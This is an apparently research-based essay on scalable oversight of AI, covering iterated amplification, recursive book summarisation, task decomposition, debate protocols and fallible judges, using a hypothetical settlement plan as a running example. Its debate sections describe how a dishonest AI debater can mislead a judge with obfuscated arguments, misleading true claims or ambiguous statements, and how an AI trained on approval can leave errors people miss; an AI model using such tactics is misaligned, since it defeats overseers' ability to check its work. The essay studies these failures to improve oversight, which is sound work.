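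*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory. It attributes the million-step result to combining splitting with cross-checking, but its mathematics covers claims that agents can soundly certify one at a time. It leaves out exchanges whose messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong", a description that fits many summaries and most arguments about value.

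The figure of 97 percent also depends heavily on readers making their mistakes independently. Suppose one mistake in ten comes from a passage so misleading that every reader gets it wrong. The chance of a tree with no mistakes then falls to about 32 percent, and adding more readers to each step barely improves it. If all the mistakes are of this kind, voting doesn't help and the chance is 0.0015 percent again.

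Meyerson and colleagues ran into this problem even in a puzzle whose steps were nearly identical. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to decide. They found that very long or badly formatted answers were a sign that the model was confused, and discarding these answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

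Using different models as judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

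HCH looks especially vulnerable because all its readers are copies of one person and share every blind spot. Recruiting different people is the remedy when the task is to work out what the plan will do. But it has a drawback when the task is to say whether the result is good, because people with different blind spots often have different values too, and the verdict is supposed to be the judge's own.

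We might give the factual questions to a varied group and keep the evaluative ones for copies of the judge. But anyone who condenses ten pages into one has to decide what is important, so whoever writes the summaries does some of the evaluating. It is also hard to tell whether a shared omission is a mistake. If every copy of the judge leaves out the noise from the railway, they may all have overlooked it, or the judge may not mind noise, and a vote among the copies would give the same result either way.

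### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody can hire ten billion copies of a judge. Iterated amplification is a way of training a model to do their work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it for a person H and a model X, which begins by answering at random. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of X. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

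1. H takes a question and asks X a subquestion that would help. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and which final answers H gives.
3. H′ stands in for H on many more questions, again with help from X, and the program records the answers.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

At first X is no help, so H can answer only questions easy enough to do alone. X learns to answer those. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, X learns to answer the harder questions too, and so on. If all goes well, X eventually approximates a huge team of copies of H, although nobody ever runs more than one level of the tree at a time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the basic version as repeatedly training a model M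 to imitate a person who has access to M.

The method can also handle documents that H could never read in full. H sees only the question and small parts of the document, and tries to split the question into smaller questions that depend on less and less of the document, until each depends on a single fact.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item would end up after a fixed way of shuffling 64 items was repeated, for example, 40 times. The algorithm split this into two questions, first where the item would be after 20 shuffles, and then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. It kept halving the number of shuffles until it reached questions about a single shuffle, which it answered correctly. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly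 as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per problem of how to split and combine questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These results show that training can be stable even though X learns from a team that includes X. They provide little evidence about whether the method would work for plans and settlements, since every question in the experiments had a known decomposition and a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

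Their argument that people can do so rests partly on the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness leads to others about particular routes and groups of passengers, and the one about cost to others about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Most of the questions that aren't broken down further are factual, such as how often the system would be out of service. But to combine the answers, the person has to decide how to weigh benefits against each other, which risks to accept, and how much to care about the distant future. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgments from the way the person combines the answers, while it learns to answer the factual questions.

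They contrast this with predicting what people would prefer without their cognitive limitations. Such a prediction needs a model of human thinking, and they say the data can't determine which model is right, because we never observe people's true preferences. This resembles the multiplicity problem for enhanced judges. Iterated amplification avoids the problem by using only decisions that an actual person makes about a question and a few answers.

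The method requires that a person with several copies of X do better than X alone, and some of the difficulty comes back in that requirement. Christiano and colleagues say the improvement can be small and the decomposition inefficient, so long as the answers to the subquestions help at all. For the shuffling problem, "better" means more often correct, but the transit system has no independent measure of which design is better, so a better answer there has to mean something like the one the person would give after seeing the subanswers. That definition is reasonable if more information tends to improve the person's judgment, but the training would not detect a case where it makes the judgment worse.

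The finished model also answers directly, without keeping the tree, and may reach its answer in a completely different way, including by treating the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But it is a drawback for a judge who wants to know why the model rejected the settlement, since there may no longer be any pieces to examine.

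### Summaries of books the judge has not read

The closest trial of judging a text that the judge has not read is an OpenAI study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise whole books in much the same way as the 11,111 readings would condense the plan. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a page or two, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised the summaries, ten to thirteen at a time, and repeated this at higher levels until one summary covered the book. For context, the program also showed the model earlier summaries from the same level.

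People trained the model by writing summaries for single steps and by choosing the better of two summaries it had produced. They compared each summary only with the text the model was given, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Together, these took over 50 times as long as a single step.

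Wu and colleagues tested this method on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5, scores that people's summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

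The summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual steps. A step could be a faithful summary of a mistaken summary and still get a good rating, and Wu and colleagues found that errors from lower levels built up on the way to the top. Raters also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting raters consult the original passage whenever something looked wrong, but it would have complicated the task, and their models could take in only a little text at a time.

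Some of the losses came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about mysteries, in which an early detail becomes important only at the end, and about themes built up through small signs of love or resentment. Each sign may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can disappear even if every summary is good. This seems the most serious loss for the settlement plan, because a slow shift of power towards one office could run through 500 pages without being worth a sentence in the summary of any ten-page section.

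Other losses probably had more to do with the model. It confused characters with one another, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he was president. Later models can read a whole novel at once and would make fewer of these mistakes. But a judge who can take in only ten pages would still have trouble with the hand and the scattered themes, because those problems come from how much each reader can see.

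The plan might be easier to split up than a novel in some respects. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and the model's summaries of them ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh. A book with no plot may lose less when it is split up, because its chapters depend less on one another. But a settlement's services depend on one another, so the plan may be closer to a novel on the points that matter most.

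The summaries changed significantly when the program cut the same book in different places. Moving the cuts could presumably also change a verdict based on the summaries, and nothing about a 100,000-page plan determines where the cuts should go.

The other finding supports starting from questions. Wu and colleagues tried to answer 100 questions about books and films from the summary at the top of the tree. They could answer 10 correctly from ordinary summaries, and 29 when the model was shown the question at every step so that it could look for relevant information. The sample was small, and the model had to work through the whole text again for each question. Still, the result suggests that someone who knows what to ask can recover much of what a summary loses.

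### Letting the AI choose the pieces

In most later work, language models both split the question and answer the parts, partly so that people can check the reasoning as well as the result. In a 2022 primer on factored cognition, Ought argues for supervising a system's individual steps rather than training it only on final outcomes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning*, by researchers mostly at the AI company Anthropic, reports that a model's stated reasoning was a better guide to how it reached its answer when it broke the question into subquestions.

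Splitting can also make the answers worse. In the talk *Task Decomposition for AI Control*, Sandoval (2025) reported that models completed fewer simple programming tasks when the work was split into isolated pieces, though he expects splitting to be more useful on complex tasks. He later published the work with Cody Rushing.

A judge who reviews pieces that an AI has chosen is in a weaker position than the judge in HCH. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. In one version, a model split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the person, and then combined the answers for the person to review.

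Groups of three were slightly more accurate with the subtasks (64.5 percent) than people who had no help (62.5 percent). But on the questions the model got wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. In one set of detailed plans, they also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans (84.9 percent compared with 89.7 percent), though they did better on the safe ones. The overall gain therefore came from agreeing with the model more often when it was right, and the people became less useful as a check on it.

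Shi and colleagues did not run the comparison as a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish that the subtasks caused this. A plausible explanation, though, is that on one set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so people were mostly looking over its answers. In HCH, the judge at the root at least decides what to ask. If the AI that wrote the settlement plan also chose the questions about it, a judge could answer them all correctly and never learn about the reservoir.

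### Correct pieces, wrong total

A tree can also fail when every answer in it is correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe to deploy. People would have to combine a very large body of research into one estimate of the risk, which is the sort of question decomposition is for.

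Their first concern is that some subtasks would still be hard. One subtask might be to judge how much we can learn about the next AI from an experiment on a model trained to misbehave. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing schemes, including iterated amplification, assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. Decomposition can still be useful if the subtasks are easier than the original question, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of the research they have in mind. The settlement plan has similar subtasks. Different judges can assess how much privacy a police station's cameras take away and how much safety they add, but somebody then has to decide whether the added safety is worth the lost privacy.

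They also worry about how the answers depend on one another. In their example, agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the risk is much higher, because they may all fail if the theory is wrong.

The same thing can happen with the settlement's water. Suppose ten copies of the judge each examine one of its ten wells, and each correctly reports a 10 percent chance that the well will run dry in a drought. A judge who treats the wells as independent will put the chance of losing all ten at one in ten billion. If they all draw on the same underground source, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. Treating the wells as independent can also overstate the risk. If the settlement needs every well to keep working, its chance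 of getting through a drought is 35 percent if the wells are independent, but could be 90 percent if they share a single source.

No copy made an error here, so having three people examine each well would not help. The reports leave out the fact that the wells share a source, because a copy who examines one well has no reason to mention the others. A careful judge at the root could ask what the ten wells have in common. This would reveal connections the judge can think of, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to remain unknown.

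They add that groups of results can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, we could toss two coins and set a third to heads if they match and tails if they don't. Knowing one coin would then tell us nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two would tell us the third. So even checking every pair of pages, which would take 28,000 years, could miss a conflict that involves three pages.

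An AI could select a few important pages for the judge to consider together, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the judge would have to trust its selection. They also argue that training an AI on human approval tends to leave the errors that people are least likely to notice. A plan from such an AI might contain very few flaws on any page, but most of them might be flaws that all the readers would miss. An error rate of 0.1 percent measured on ordinary documents is therefore a poor guide to such a plan.

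One technique they suggest borrowing from safety engineering is a Bayesian belief network, a map of which pieces of evidence depend on which others. With such a map, the judge could calculate the risk to the wells correctly. But somebody has to draw the map first, and copies who each see one part of the plan can draw the connections within that part but can't see those between distant parts.

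## Explaining an option step by step to a judge

The AI that wrote the settlement plan may understand connections between distant pages that no reader of ten pages could find. So we could ask the AI to explain why the plan is good and have the judge check the explanation one step at a time, instead of asking copies of the judge to work out which questions matter. This simplifies the judge's job, because following an argument is often much easier than thinking of it. Few people would come up with a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but many can follow Euclid's. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list.

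A claim tree sets out an explanation as a claim, the subclaims that support it, and the evidence for each. The top claim, or root, might be that residents of the settlement will have good medical care. Its subclaims might be that there are enough clinics, that people can reach them while they are open, and that the staff are competent. Each subclaim has subclaims of its own, until the tree reaches single pages of the plan. At every level, the tree also includes the claim that the subclaims together are enough to establish the claim above them. If the root is false, at least one of the claims directly below it must therefore be false. The same reasoning applies at each level, so a false root always has a chain of false claims below it, ending in a false leaf, which is a claim with no subclaims.

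### One path through the plan

The judge could check every step of the tree, but that might take as long as the 11,111 readings. Debate is a way to check only one path. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. One AI defends an answer with subclaims. An equally capable opponent picks the subclaim it considers weakest, and the defender has to support it with further subclaims. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. In the idealised version, the defender wins if the judge can confidently verify that last claim, and the opponent wins otherwise, even if the judge thinks the claim is probably true.

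Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a computer program. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value, and the defender traces through it line by line. The opponent then contests a single line that relies on an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

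For the settlement plan, the judge would start with the ten-page summary at the root. The opponent would pick one of those pages, and the judge would read the ten pages it condenses. After four such choices, the judge would reach ten pages of the plan itself. One person could finish all five readings in a little over four hours.

The opponent can also raise conflicts that no reader of the summaries would see. If it has read the whole plan, it can contest the claim that people can reach the clinics while they are open, and quote both page 300 and page 71,000. In HCH, a copy of the judge would have to think to ask about this. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes illustrated debate with two models that each propose a destination and then offer critiques.

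Debate depends on its being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In trials with people as both debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found several tricks that favoured the liar, and they changed the rules to stop them:

- A debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. The new rules let the opponent contest whether the claims support the answer.
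- A debater could say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later. The new rules save a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, and the opponent can question this copy, which doesn't know where the debate went next.
- Whether a claim is true can itself be unclear, so debaters now argue about which of two answers is better.

The first of these tricks is much like getting ants to approve an anteater farm one movement at a time. The new rule helps only if the opponent can explain to the judge what the movements would produce together.

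### Whether the judge can follow any explanation

Debate needs a strong assumption: for every question, there is a claim tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. We can build up the claims this covers one level at a time. Let D₀ be the set of claims the judge can verify directly. Then

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ, plus every claim that has an explanation made up entirely of claims in Dₖ.

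The assumption holds exactly when the correct answer to every question belongs to one of these sets. This requirement is weaker than HCH's, because HCH also needs the judge's copies to find the tree, while debate only needs a capable AI to be able to find it.

The judge may still be unable to understand an option explained step by step. Some pages of a plan may rest on concepts no person has, and the AI can explain these only if its definitions eventually lead back to terms the judge knows. Even then, a short claim at the bottom of the tree of claims may use terms defined several levels above it, so the judge may need a lot of context to understand a single sentence.

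Experts' knowledge is often hard to explain this way too. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident of an answer much more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Experts' concepts let them argue briefly, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than anything simpler. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a version of the argument that humans can check may be far too long for the AI to write, even if the AI's own version is short. This difference in length is the reason for exploring only one path.

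### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

In 2020, Ought tested whether people can judge a claim tree when each person sees only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a tree supporting the claim, even if the claim was false, and another expert added quotations from the review to undermine each step.

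Some judges saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims, and said how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a tree of claims passed only if every step in it passed. This tested how well people judge steps rather than testing debate, since no opponent chose a path through the tree.

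The analysis used 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations. At depth 2, the tree had a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 100% | 82% | 91% |
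| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 8% | 36% | 42% |

At depth 2, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It was therefore right about 69 percent of the claims, a modest improvement over the 51 percent it would have gotten by rejecting every claim. The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from only two accepted claims.

The figures also overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. One setting determined which judgment to use when people disagreed about a step, and the other determined how high that judgment had to be for the step to pass. Ought fitted both separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 percent. At depth 2, this meant taking roughly the lowest judgment of each step and passing the step if it was above 23 percent. With the median judgment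 and a threshold of 75 percent, precision falls to 60 percent, recall to 25 percent and accuracy to 55 percent. The choice matters so much because people disagreed widely about the same steps. The results also don't establish that depth 2 works better than depth 1.

Recall is low partly because every step must pass. The trees at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average, so if judges independently accepted each sound step 81 percent of the time, they would accept only about 42 percent of true claims.

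Ought used a middle setting to study individual mistakes, and nine false claims passed under it. In eight of them, judges didn't notice that something was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal could use only quotations, which can't show that something is absent.

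Under the same setting, 12 true claims failed, some because the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. In one review, the critic describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman worn down by other people's rudeness. She puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils a plot twist in her book. A reader can tell from the whole paragraph that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence is much evidence of that. Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like this. A larger tree could include every scene, but a judge would still have to read the scenes together to notice the approval, which is the kind of difficulty holists raise about value.

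The experiment had other limitations. The people who wrote the claims worked for Ought, knew the experiment's purpose, and were told to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2. Some judges at that depth also saw more text than those at depth 1. The claims stayed close to what the reviews said, so we can learn little from the results about arguments that require larger inferences.

### Flaws that neither side can find

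Debate lets the judge skip most of the tree because the opponent knows where to look for a flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know something is wrong but neither can tell where.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to show is not prime but extremely hard to factor. An honest debater says that it has factors other than 1 and itself, and offers a proof that a standard test for whether a number is prime is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims, that there is no such factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these must be false, but an honest debater who always knew which one to contest could factor the number. Otherwise, the honest debater can only guess, and the dishonest debater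 can split the next range in the same way.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because the honest proof is much easier to inspect. But the same thing happened in ordinary language, when debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe. The debater argues for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, then repeats the process. After many rounds, they either are defending something true or have gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

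Honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Two honest trees for the physics problems had 20 to 30 claims each when they were less than half finished, and a mistake in almost any of those claims could have undermined the whole argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

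Suppose the case for the settlement plan has 10,000 leaves and one of them is false. The opponent may recognise the plan as a type that tends to fail without knowing why this one would. If it has to guess, it has a one in 10,000 chance of leading the judge to the false leaf, so after five readings the judge would almost certainly reach a true claim and the plan would win. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

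### Probabilities in place of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer, and another, the estimator, says how likely that answer is to be right. They then repeat these steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
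2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover gains points if the new probabilities show an error in the direction it named, and loses points if they show the opposite.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error shrinks to one percentage point or less. The prover therefore gains very little from the later rounds, and it can't gain much at the start either unless the estimator already agrees with its answer.

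An honest prover can win under two conditions. It must know the correct answer to every subclaim in its tree, and the tree must be stable, so that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the claim above them. More exactly, a step is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all the studies, is enough to make the claim false. If we choose that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being reversed and the claim always becomes false, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because reversing any one of them makes it false.

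Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal from a tree with *d* levels of subclaims. With four levels, that is about 256 debates if ρ is 4, but 10,000, the number of leaves in the tree, if each claim needs all ten of its subclaims. If an honest prover can find only unstable trees, the method rejects its correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Dishonest provers lose on average whether or not their trees are stable.

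The estimator's computation also grows by a factor of 2³ᵠ when a step has *q* subclaims, or about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every question. The opponent either shows that the defender's argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim to pursue. If the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the argument is too sensitive because one bad paper would overturn the majority, so the opponent can object and win. If the defender says that two-thirds support it and the claim is false, at least a sixth of the papers must be misdescribed. The opponent can then pick one of the supposedly favourable papers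 at random, with at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can succeed with far fewer than about ρᵈ queries if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions and assumes nothing about how people arrive at them. This is a serious limit for the settlement, where a single poisoned reservoir could make the plan a disaster. A more robust plan would be easier to defend. If the settlement had several independent sources of water, the claim that residents will have enough to drink would not depend on every report about every pipe.

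### People and weaker models as judges

These theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Actual judges make mistakes, and experiments suggest that debate helps them only sometimes.

The clearest recent result with people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, then chose again after reading a short debate between two copies of a language model. Among the roughly half of participants who started with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still close to guessing. People who heard from a single AI arguing for one answer did not improve. Combining people's answers in a vote weighted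 by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3 percent. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell after debate.

People are too slow to judge every answer a model gives during training, so researchers also want to know whether weaker models can supply the reward for stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with debate than with the proposer alone, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

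In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions less carefully when they had a critic. One judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's statements instead. In the successful pairings, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals.

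That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check code with little effort, but the critics in this experiment didn't need a long path through a tree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a different way to help weak judges: the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This depends less on the judge's ability to resist persuasion, though somebody still has to ensure that the AIs have found the point that matters.

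### How many checks a fallible judge needs

If a judge can make mistakes, more checks don't always make the verdict better. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when a person can reliably verify an AI's answer through such checks. In their main example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, picks one at random, and asks the AI for the relevant entries. The organiser then compares these with the original records, so the AI can't hide a conflict by answering falsely.

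Let *q* be the greatest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let *c* be the least chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails. Each added check therefore makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also adds another point where a mistake by the person or the AI could cause a true claim to be rejected.

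Suppose each check would expose a false claim one time in four, and the AI always supplies the right evidence. A judge who performs 99 percent of checks correctly needs 11 of them to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5 percent, and will accept a true claim at least 89 percent of the time. A judge who performs 95 percent correctly needs 12 checks, and is guaranteed to accept a true claim only 54 percent of the time. If the plan has only one false leaf among 10,000, even a perfect judge who picks leaves at random needs nearly 30,000 checks to keep the risk below 5 percent, about three times as many as checking every leaf once.

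Several small checks can be better than one large one. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who verifies an AI's answer by multiplying two grids of numbers has a 6.2 percent risk of accepting a false answer. Five smaller random checks with the same total effort reduce the risk to 3.3 percent. The result depends on assumptions about how hard each task is, and no people took part. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet the same standard.

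A judge may also want to know which steps an AI's conclusion depended on, and people seem to be very bad at identifying them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning that AI models wrote while solving grade-school maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, people had to say which of four earlier sentences would have changed it if removed. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Taking more time didn't help. Answers that at least half of the participants agreed on were right only about 40 percent of the time.

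This is a smaller problem for claim trees than it may seem, because the study examined what caused the model to write a sentence, while the judge of a claim tree checks whether the subclaims support the claim. An AI can give a sound argument for a conclusion it reached another way, and Barnes and Christiano point out that even honest debaters may have to do this. But a judge who reads the AI's reasoning to find out why it chose this settlement could easily be misled.

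### When the contested step is about what is good

Judges in these experiments were never asked whether anything was good. The programming problems, logic puzzles and maths problems had answers that a computer could check, the physics problems had right answers, and the statements about science were true or false. Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave out statements without a definite truth value. Ought's experiment with film reviews comes closest, but its judges had to work out what a critic thought of a film, not whether the film was good.

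*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to score well by exploiting flaws in their training signal, but warns that value judgments may behave differently. Without an objective answer to rely on, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one, and so may people. If a debate about the settlement ends with whether the added safety of cameras is worth the lost privacy, the judge's answer might depend on whether the AIs spent the previous four steps discussing burglaries or informers. Nobody can look up the right answer afterwards to see which discussion misled the judge.

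It is also unclear what the judge should conclude about the plan if the defender loses such a step. A proof fails if one step fails, but a settlement can be good even if it has noisy streets and an ugly town hall. A capable opponent will find something the judge dislikes in any plan for a million people, so if one bad feature is enough to lose the debate, almost every plan will lose. The defender could instead claim that the good features outweigh the bad ones, but then the judge has to weigh thousands of features, most of which they have never seen.

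The protocol by Li and colleagues allows other rules for combining answers, such as a majority vote. But the debaters and the judge must agree on the rule at the start, and the judge must be able to confirm that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim above them. For papers about a drug, a majority vote is at least plausible. For clinics, cameras and reservoirs, it would accept an option with a poisoned water supply if the option also had two pleasant parks.

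## When judgments on parts determine a judgment on the whole

Suppose a settlement could have a tannery, a reservoir, both or neither. Let *a* be 1 if it has the tannery and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* do the same for the reservoir. A judge looks at each feature alone and rates it as worth 1. Two different rules fit those ratings:

- the sum rule, v = a + b;
- the clash rule, v = a + b − 3ab.

| | Neither | Tannery only | Reservoir only | Both |
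|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clash rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The clash rule would make sense if the tannery drained into the reservoir. Its extra term is zero unless both features are present, so it doesn't affect the judge's rating of either feature alone. We could replace the −3 with any other number *c* and the two features together would be worth 2 + *c*, so the separate ratings put no limit on the value of the pair.

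This is much like plus and quus, which agree on every sum a person has done and differ on others. With only two features, the judge can settle the matter by looking at both together. But suppose the judge can take in an option with at most 20 features present, and the AI proposes one with 21. We can add to any rule the term

c × a₁ × a₂ × … × a₂₁,

which is zero unless all 21 features are there. The new rule agrees with the old one on every option the judge can take in, and *c* can be large enough to reverse the verdict on the option the AI proposed.

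### When values add up

The sum rule needs separability, which fails for clinic hours and bus timetables. The clash rule violates it too, because a tannery improves a settlement that has no reservoir and harms one that has. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives the exact definition. Take any group of parts, let *x* and *y* be two ways those parts could be, and let *z* and *z′* be two ways everything else could be. Preferences are separable if, for every such group,

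(x, z) is better than (y, z) exactly when (x, z′) is better than (y, z′).

Violations can also occur in ordinary choices. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) considers a voter in a referendum with two questions, whose favourite outcome is yes on the first and no on the second, and whose least favourite is no on both. The questions might be whether to build a library and a swimming pool, respectively. This voter's preference about the pool depends on what happens to the library. If the library passes, the voter wants the pool to fail, perhaps because of the cost. If the library fails, the voter wants the pool to pass.

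Gerard Debreu proved the main theorem about sums in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). Suppose the judge's preferences are separable, at least three parts make a difference to them, and tiny changes to an option never make its ranking jump. Then we can give each part a score of its own, such that the better of two options always has the higher total:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

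The scores are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) restates the theorem for groups of parts, so a "part" could be the whole water system rather than just one page about it.

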